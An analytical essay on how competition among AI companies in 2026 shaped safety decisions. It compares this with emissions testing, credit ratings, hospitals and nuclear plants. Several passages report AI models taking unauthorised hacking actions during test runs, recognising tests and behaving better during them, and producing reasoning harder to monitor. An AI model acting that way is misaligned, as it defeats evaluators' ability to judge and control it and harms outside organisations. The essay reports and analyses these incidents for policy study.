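Many regulated firms had bought AI on condition of zero data retention, meaning that the provider discards their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, under terms that required it to keep the data for at least 30 days. The company argued that a sophisticated attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless, and that only stored records would reveal the pattern.

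Anthropic's data retention policy for its Mythos and Fable models was a safety measure partly for the benefit of outsiders. The company warned of "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that it said could detect misuse across related interactions without keeping customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Within a month, Anthropic had announced a softer version of its policy. It had already chosen not to apply the rule to the latest version of Opus, another of its models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

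Anthropic released an early version of the new system in November. Customers still have to keep records for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the conversation that triggered it.

The customers' objections were mostly legal and practical. A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers and change contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Law firms and drug companies have rules about who may read privileged documents or safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review anything suspicious. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your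 cloud* (2026) reports that customers objected to who would do the review, not to review itself. Much of what these buyers demanded came from regulations they had to follow, so a supplier with less regulated customers might not have faced the same demands.

Competition may have improved the safeguard here. Anthropic kept the monitoring and removed much of its drawback for buyers, which it might not have done so quickly without a rival's offer. But until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention, so for them the company suspended a protection it had called necessary.

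Customers are now also responsible for reviewing. That should work well if a thief has stolen a customer's login details, because the customer wants to stop the thief. It may work less well if the customer's own employee or AI agent is harming somebody else, because the customer then has to investigate itself and may prefer not to disclose what it finds.

Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security cautions that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so they don't represent the whole market. The requirements Anthropic lists cover monitoring, storage and review, but not tests for dangerous capabilities or protection against model theft, partly because the talks were about data.

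It is unclear how much the original rule cost Anthropic. thezvi lists the trouble over data retention among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, along with several models that people disliked and strong competition from OpenAI. Other commercial pressures towards safety may be developing. Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurance could add to the pressure, but there seems to be little public evidence that insurance terms already affect which AI model a business buys.

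### Rewarding what buyers can see

Customers who want a safer model will pay extra for it only if they can recognise it. In an invented example, every customer would pay $10 more for a safer assistant, and the research needed to make it safer costs the company $4 per customer. If everyone can tell that the assistant is safer, the company gains $6 per customer. If only three in ten can tell, it collects an average of $3 per customer and loses $1. A public gesture that costs $1 per customer and convinces half of them brings in an average of $5, a gain of $4. When few customers can tell, the company therefore does better by spending on the gesture than on the research.

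About 60 per cent of Zou's participants didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations, although companies publish their policies on this. If only the other 40 per cent responded to a promise not to train, a company would recover about $1.20 per user a month instead of $2.97. Zou found that knowing the policy was a better predictor of whether people used privacy tools than their level of concern was, which suggests that clearer information would make customers reward good conduct more.

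The dispute with the Pentagon was unusually easy to follow because Anthropic had refused to sign and OpenAI had signed, but it was much harder to judge what the two contracts would have allowed. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement contained the same core protections Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. If so, some of the customers who left OpenAI were punishing the timing and appearance of the deal. If the protections were weaker, they had reason to leave but no way to check.

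Anthropic's refusal also covered only some military uses. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thought the military might already have used Claude to plan strikes. She gave Anthropic half of the blame, saying it had spent years exaggerating what such models could do and the government had believed it. People who downloaded Claude that weekend rewarded the refusal without penalizing Anthropic for its earlier marketing.

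The refusal was costly enough to be some evidence that Anthropic's owners would give up money for a principle about weapons and surveillance. Customers could not learn from it whether Anthropic isolates its training computers properly or would notice a model that hides its mistakes.

Even a model's maker can't fully observe how safe it is. Anthropic told investors that a model's possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*. A buyer comparing two companies' test results would therefore be relying on figures that neither company fully trusts, and the model that looked safer might only be better at recognising a test.

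Large customers could do some of the checking for everyone else, because a bank and a student often use the same underlying model. The eight bank security chiefs who worked with Anthropic on data storage helped change its product. If they also insisted on seeing independent test results before renewing a contract, smaller customers would benefit without reading the results themselves. But large customers would still base their demands on their own losses.

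## What competition did to safety and honesty in other markets

Economists have compared firms that face many rivals with firms that face few in several older industries. Competition made conduct worse in some and may have improved it in others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the harm falls on customers themselves and whether firms can compete by cutting prices.

### When the customer wants leniency

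In New York State, private garages, petrol stations and car dealers test car emissions for the state, which fixes the price. Between 2007 and 2010 a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A driver with a faulty car wants it to pass, because a failure means a repair bill, while the pollution mostly harms other people. The garage wants the driver to come back, because servicing and repairs earn far more than the test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

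Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests from those years at 11,423 sites. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and controlled for neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Since only about 7 cars in 100 failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

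Pass rates might, for innocent reasons, be higher where there are more garages, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. The test reads a car's computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the computer's stored warnings. Erasing them also leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older cars. An extra rival garage raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate.

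Nearby rivals also raised pass rates only where garages could lose customers to them. At the 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby garages. Owners of luxury cars, who switch garages less often, got no extra leniency from competition either. Garages in their first year of testing, which couldn't attract drivers with an introductory price, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

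Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival nearby. They suggest that the cars that passed instead might each pollute 20 times as much as the average car. On that assumption, the extra pollution equalled that of nearly 800,000 average cars. The state tried to catch cheats, making nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoking 66 licences.

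The study can't prove that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open and nobody watched the mechanics at work. It also can't show whether garages would have been as lenient if they could have competed on price.

Credit ratings involve a similar conflict of interest. A company that borrows by issuing bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors use the rating for free. Investors want an accurate rating, but the company wants a high one because it can then borrow more cheaply. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business, and many policymakers thought competition would improve it.

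Economists could test this because a third agency, Fitch, grew much faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, its share of ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, examined how the two older agencies' ratings changed as Fitch's share grew.

When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings were higher by the equivalent of moving one firm in five up a step, for example from A− to A, or one in nine with stricter controls. The ratings were also less informative, matching bond interest rates less closely and predicting default less accurately. In one of the paper's calculations, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely as those it rated as safe to default within three years where Fitch's share was low,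 but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

One explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for accuracy because it expects to earn money from it later. Competition reduces those future earnings, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. Becker and Milbourn point out that defaults are rare and can come years after a rating, so investors are slow to discover that an agency has become careless. The increase in ratings was also larger for firms with more debt, which fits the idea that agencies were pleasing the companies that paid them.

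Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have changed anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked whether default had become harder to predict in those industries, but found that firms' accounts predicted it as well as before. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines Fitch's effect on corporate ratings and sets this explanation against the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

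The effect of competition also seems to depend on which rival gains business. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, finds that the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

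Carmakers have also cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The article describes a study that used more reliable data on actual emissions and found more cheating where competition was fiercer, as measured by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. Unlike New York's garages, carmakers set their own prices.

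The effects of dishonesty can also cancel out when competitors all do it. Bennett and colleagues describe an earlier study of competing liver-transplant centres, which put patients in intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. This had a negligible effect on patients' health because rival centres did the same, so the livers went to much the same people as if everyone had been honest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect AI companies' cuts to safety to cancel out in a similar way, though these cuts might also harm outsiders.

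### When the customer is the one at risk

Hospital patients want good care, so one might expect competition for them to improve it. England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition under two sets of rules. In the 1990s hospitals negotiated prices with the local health authorities that bought care for people in their area. From 2006 the government fixed the price of almost every treatment, and patients could choose their hospital.

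Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, studied heart attack deaths from 1991 to 1999. They measured competition in several ways, each based on the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Death rates were higher in areas with more competition. The gap was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition most actively, and narrowed as policy began to discourage it. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition more than cancelled out the gains from better medical technology.

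In their later journal article, Propper, Burgess and Gossage explain that hospitals competed mainly on price and that buyers had little information about quality. Waiting times, which buyers could see, fell in competitive areas, while hospitals there seem to have cut back on care that nobody was measuring. But people having heart attacks don't compare hospitals, so a hospital loses little business by treating them worse. It might have improved other services at the same time, in which case the total effect on patients' health could have been better than the heart-attack figures suggest.

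The 2006 rules removed the reason to skimp, because a hospital could no longer win contracts by charging less. Doctors also had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. Nearly all had the same change of rules, but it mattered more for hospitals with rivals nearby than for those alone in their area.

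Deaths fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Gaynor and colleagues found that a 10 per cent fall in market concentration, which measures how far a few hospitals dominate an area, went with a 2.46 per cent fall in the death rate from heart attacks. The average death rate was 13.2 per cent, so this is a fall of about a third of a percentage point. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) puts the difference in survival between the most and least competitive areas at 2.3 percentage points. Hospitals with more rivals didn't spend more, and their patients went home slightly sooner. Gaynor and colleagues found no such pattern between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, so it doesn't seem to continue an older trend.

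Later studies of the same reform are less encouraging. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, used the records of almost 600,000 patients from 2002 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths from heart attack or stroke once they distinguished types of each condition and allowed for changes over time in how age and other characteristics affect survival. They found that the reform reduced deaths after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5 per cent, but the margin of error extended almost to zero.

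The reform may have made care worse for planned operations. *Effects of Market Structure and Patient Choice on Hospital Quality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2019) measured the share of patients who returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days. The reform raised this share by 0.57 percentage points for hip replacements, from 5.72 per cent, and by 0.30 points for knee replacements, from 1.9 per cent. It had no effect on the share for heart bypass surgery.

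Moscelli and colleagues think money explains the difference. A hospital gains from attracting another patient only if the fixed price exceeds the cost of the extra treatment. They calculate that hospitals lost more on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses. If a hospital loses £500 on each operation (an invented figure) but keeps its standards high out of a sense of duty, those standards will bring in more patients and bigger losses once patients can choose freely. The hospital then has a reason to let its standards slip.

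American evidence is just as mixed. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices, while private insurers negotiate prices. Most studies of Medicare patients find that competition reduces deaths from heart attacks. But one study of Los Angeles, which Moscelli and colleagues (2018) cite, found that competition for Medicare patients raised mortality, while competition for patients in private plans lowered it.

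### When an accident stops the firm's own sales

A nuclear power station endangers people whether or not they buy its electricity, and buyers can't tell which station their electricity comes from. Competition could do little for safety if safety depended on customers rewarding it. When American states deregulated electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

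Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. The sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity. The comparison counted fires, emergency shutdowns and cases where the regulator escalated its enforcement, according to a summary published by LSE (2014).

Hausman's explanation is that competition gives plant managers a reason to avoid safety incidents. A reactor that has shut down produces no electricity to sell, and a company that depends on market prices loses that revenue immediately. The owner therefore bears part of the cost of being unsafe, as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies.

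Deregulation may have improved reactor safety less than earlier research suggested. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems of data and method in research on emergency shutdowns and finds much weaker effects, which disappear when 2008 and 2009 are left out. The studies provide little evidence that deregulation made reactors less safe, and only weak evidence that it made them safer. Emergency shutdowns are so rare that even a sizeable increase might be hard to detect. The plant sales also changed owners, managers and prices all at once, so any change in safety can't be attributed to competition alone.

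### Which results fit the theory

The table compares the field studies with the predictions of Dewatripont and Tirole, who expect competition to change conduct only where prices are fixed, and then in whichever direction customers prefer.

| Market | Does the customer bear the harm? | Can prices move? | Predicted effect of competition | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Very little of it | No | Worse conduct | More lenient passes |
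| Credit ratings | No, investors do | Apparently | No change | Higher, less informative ratings |
| Carmakers' emissions | Very little of it | Yes | No change | More cheating |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Patients do, but health authorities did the buying | Yes | No change | More heart-attack deaths, shorter waits |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Yes | No | Better care, if the price covers the cost | Fewer deaths in some studies, more readmissions after some operations |
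| US nuclear plants | Only as a neighbour | Yes, after the sales | No change | Little change, or some improvement |

The emissions tests fit the theory best. The hospital results after 2006 fit it partly, since the gains depended on the condition and the price. The nuclear results also fit, although Hausman explains them by the owner's losses, while the theory relies on owners' ethics.

The three other cases don't fit, because conduct got worse even though prices could move. In two of them, the buyer couldn't see the conduct. Health authorities knew what a hospital charged but little about how many of its heart-attack patients should have survived, and drivers couldn't measure their cars' exhaust. When buyers can't see quality, a firm can cut its price and recover the money by cutting quality. The irrelevance result doesn't cover conduct that is never discovered.

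Credit ratings fail for another reason. The reduced-stakes effect relies on an owner's concern about harm staying the same as profits shrink, but the value of a reputation shrinks with profits. If firms behave well mainly to protect their reputations, competition could worsen their conduct even with flexible prices. These studies didn't measure how much owners cared about harm, so they don't show which motive was at work.

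Laboratory experiments can assign people to compete at random, which none of the field studies could do, but their results also conflict. Bennett and colleagues cite several that link competition to unethical behaviour. Dewatripont and Tirole cite one by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2022) that is more favourable to markets, in which participants shared money more generously after trading successfully with each other. These experiments test slightly different things, since trading with someone isn't the same as competing against them. The AI race experiment can't resolve the conflict, because everyone in it had a rival.

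### How closely AI resembles these markets

AI companies sell many things at once, so each of these markets resembles a part of their business. A free chatbot that refuses to write scam messages is somewhat like a New York garage, in that the price can't easily fall, the user wants leniency, and someone else bears the harm. The garages' record suggests that newcomers would be the first to relax their rules. The comparison is imperfect, though, because few chatbot users want to run scams, whereas every driver with a faulty car wants it to pass.

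Outside audits of AI companies could develop the same problem as credit ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as borrowers choose their rating agencies, and a company that disliked one evaluator's findings could look for another. Competition among evaluators could then reward the most agreeable ones. METR may have less reason to please Anthropic than a rating agency has to please a borrower, because METR is a nonprofit. The study of government ratings suggests that regulators can help too. If a public body set standards for evaluators, companies would gain less by shopping around.

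Some AI models recognise a test and behave better during it, much as Volkswagen's device did. Volkswagen's engineers built the device deliberately, while a model may learn this behaviour during training without anyone intending it. The company faces a similar temptation, though, because a model that does well only in tests still helps sales. Researchers exposed the carmakers by measuring exhaust on the road, and the equivalent for AI would be monitoring models during ordinary use. OpenAI already does this for its own purposes, but outsiders mostly can't.

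The best comparison for the market in AI for businesses is English hospitals in the 1990s. Business customers can compare AI models' prices and speed but not how well each company guards its training computers. The hospitals' shorter waits and higher death rates show what can happen when buyers see only some of what matters. After 2006, hospitals competed on care that patients could find out about, and they tried less hard when each extra patient lost them money. An AI company that expects to lose money on its free users might also try less hard.

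The nuclear case suggests that competition does less damage when accidents reduce the company's income. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so AI companies have some of the same incentive. But a reactor's managers also answer to a regulator that can penalise them, and an emergency shutdown is hard to hide, while a model that exceeds its authority unnoticed may not interrupt anyone's sales.

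None of these studies provides much evidence about disasters. Hausman counted fires and shutdowns because they happen often enough to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year. Fifty reactors running for ten years would then have a 61 per cent chance of avoiding one. If new owners doubled the risk, that chance would still be 37 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence of how the owners had affected safety.

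AI is a harder case because companies replace their models every few months, and an old model's record may not apply to a more capable one. The reputational discipline that Becker and Milbourn describe was already weak for bond defaults, even though investors could eventually count them. Customers have no record by which to judge how well a company prevents a catastrophe that has never happened, so a careless company may look as good as a careful one for years. Researchers could count near misses, as they do for reactors, but this helps only if companies with fewer near misses are also less likely to cause a disaster, and nobody has enough data to check that for AI.

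## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In 2026 the leading AI companies weakened some of their safety promises while putting more resources into safety. Anthropic did both. In February it withdrew a pledge to stop training models that it couldn't make safe, and in November it postponed training its next model in order to improve security.

### The end of a pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, regardless of what its competitors did.

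A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the earlier pledge. In it, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement that blames "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

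Anthropic named its rivals as a reason for promising less, as people who fear a race to the bottom would expect. But it also gave reasons related to testing and security, and a company with no rivals would have had the same trouble with both. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

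The new policy replaces the pledge with promises that depend on what rivals do. The last row of the table follows from the other three.

| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparable, highly capable model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
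| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's position resembles that of the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which slow down only if they expect their rival to do the same. The condition is harder to meet with more than one rival, because a single careless company would release Anthropic from its promise. If each rival independently had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all of them had such measures would be 41 per cent with four rivals, but only 17 per cent with eight. Anthropic would also need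 to know that all its rivals had these measures, and it admits that it often won't have enough information about them.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before competition had tested it, since by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Customers don't seem to have punished the company for the withdrawal. Four days later, people were deleting ChatGPT and downloading Claude because of the Pentagon dispute. People notice the refusal of a military contract much more easily than a change to a policy document.

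The new version also adds some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. The company also publishes safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and grades its own progress towards them. The version that took effect in July 2026 still includes the appendix on competitors.

OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

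### What rivals copied and what they cut

The old policy led other companies to do more. Within a few months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies later built filters against requests about biological weapons that resemble Anthropic's. Anthropic introduced its filters and related safeguards in May 2025, and says it could do so alone "at reasonable costs".

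This fits Dario Amodei's hope for a race to the top, but only for measures that a company can sustain while its rivals do nothing. Anthropic dropped its promise on the more demanding safeguards before it had fully defined those safeguards. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

Companies can also save time on testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models for dangerous capabilities, compared with several months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, since automation lets testers put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but people still need time to notice dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for.

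Anthropic also loosened some protections shortly before it sold shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards it had placed on Mythos and Fable at their release. It softened its data retention rule in the same period. OpenAI, whose share sale was further off, was restricting Astra at the time. This contrast suggests the coming sale made Anthropic more eager to please customers, but some of the original safeguards may have been clumsy, as its customers said of the data rule.

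### Models that companies held back

Anthropic still held models back after withdrawing the pledge. Mythos was the first model it publicly judged too risky for general release, according to Nolan's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026). In June 2026 the company released Fable 5, which it built the same way as Mythos. Fable passes high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*.

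Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Any financial cost of the delay is hard to see in the company's accounts. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the public still couldn't buy its best model. By August, revenue was on course for $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026).

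Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos had been on general sale. But demand for its computing power exceeded supply, so it could use the same chips to sell other models. Its main loss was probably its lead, because rivals had four months to catch up. Nolan also thought that withholding the model could benefit a company preparing to sell shares in the long run. A company that calls a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful the product is.

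AI companies showed restraint again after a series of break-ins by AI agents in the summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta reported a similar incident in August. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

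Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some of its work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Most of this training had resumed by September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause.

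In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would misbehave in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But it wasn't slowing development broadly. A company that keeps its strongest model off the market loses sales but can still use the model in its own research, so withholding it hurts the company less in a race for capabilities than in a competition for customers.

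KTVU reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Google's Argon model was still in an evaluation period that autumn, according to thezvi.

OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, improved most clearly in ways that buyers would notice. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests of how models use a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent for Astra. But Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI reads for signs of trouble, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a change few customers would notice. One model is not enough evidence that customers caused this pattern, and OpenAI published both results.

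### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, many of them from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, thezvi notes, so 100 people are roughly 2 per cent of its staff, but they may include a much larger share of its best researchers. Anthropic also set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models,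 and says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

There seems to be no public estimate of what the delay costs, but a rough calculation is possible. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a new model raised revenue by 10 per cent (an invented number), a six-week delay would cost the company nearly $0.8 billion in sales. At 30 per cent, the loss would be about $2.3 billion. Anthropic's cash reserves could easily cover either. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival's newer model and stayed there.

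Anthropic's prospectus lists lost revenue among the possible costs of safety measures, according to Tech Trenches, but delaying a release can also save money. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus, quoted by The New Republic, that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month, so the announcement wasn't entirely news. The blog still accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that the company had already released its new products for the autumn. Opus 5.5 was on sale in September,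 and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed ten days before the shares began trading.

The share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors reward safety. It does suggest that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

### What prompted the caution

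Alarm is the best explanation for the summer pauses. They came within weeks of the break-ins and interrupted work that customers never see, and the companies ended most of them after changing their procedures. But alarm is hard to separate from commercial interest, because another break-in could have led to lawsuits or new laws.

Customers probably influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults would have put off many businesses. Customer pressure explains the hold on Mythos less well, because many security firms would have liked to buy it and the people the hold protected weren't necessarily customers.

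Competition for staff may matter more than competition for customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done this. However, anyone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that other companies might get a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits.

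Employees can also embarrass a company by leaving. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 8 September Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", in posts that drew more than 100 million views. Amodei published a first essay calling for a slower pace a few days later. The resignation may have hastened the essay, but it can't have caused the pauses Anthropic had already made.

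Investors give AI companies reasons both to move quickly and to be careful. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. Goldman Sachs estimates that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years, and the companies must earn a return on it. But long-term shareholders also lose if a disaster brings down the industry. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its shares began trading, having raised $81 billion. It might have waited longer to announce the delay if it had feared investors' reaction, although it had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus.

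Anthropic's legal form gives its owners some freedom to act on their own concerns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. But thezvi, who considers the trust a good governance body rather than a safety body, says the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' views therefore probably matter more than the legal structure.

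Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's conduct, because Amodei is asking for mandatory testing and for regulators who can block both releases and training. Fear of regulation may explain more in China, where officials recently announced plans for a law covering AI systems from development to use. In a column titled *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis in which only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases since 2021 came with a safety report from the developer. In the autumn of 2026 the Chinese company Tencent published an 81-page report that included outside tests. DeepSeek paid a third party to check whether its model could escape human control, and Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages after security reviews.

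Moonshot, another Chinese company, reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, so users who wanted to avoid American companies' restrictions on hacking got a weaker tool than Moonshot could have offered. Chinese companies compete hard on price, so their new caution is some evidence against the view that a race always reduces safety. However, the tests and reports cost less than delaying a release, and a published report doesn't prove that a company would hold back a dangerous model.

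### Whether safety rules shield the leading companies

Some critics think the leading companies promote safety to protect themselves from cheaper competitors. Max von Thun, who directs the competition campaign group Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let the companies "basically form a safety cartel". Von Thun believes many of their concerns are sincere, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect their position as open-weight models improve. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the companies called for a slowdown just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. Loke thinks they have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

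This criticism can apply only to rules or agreements that bind other companies, because only those can burden them. When Anthropic delays its own model, it gives its rivals an advantage.

Mandatory testing could burden smaller companies more because its cost doesn't depend much on a company's size. If the required tests cost $50 million for each new model, an invented figure, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Amodei proposes to avoid this by applying the law only to companies at the frontier, not smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

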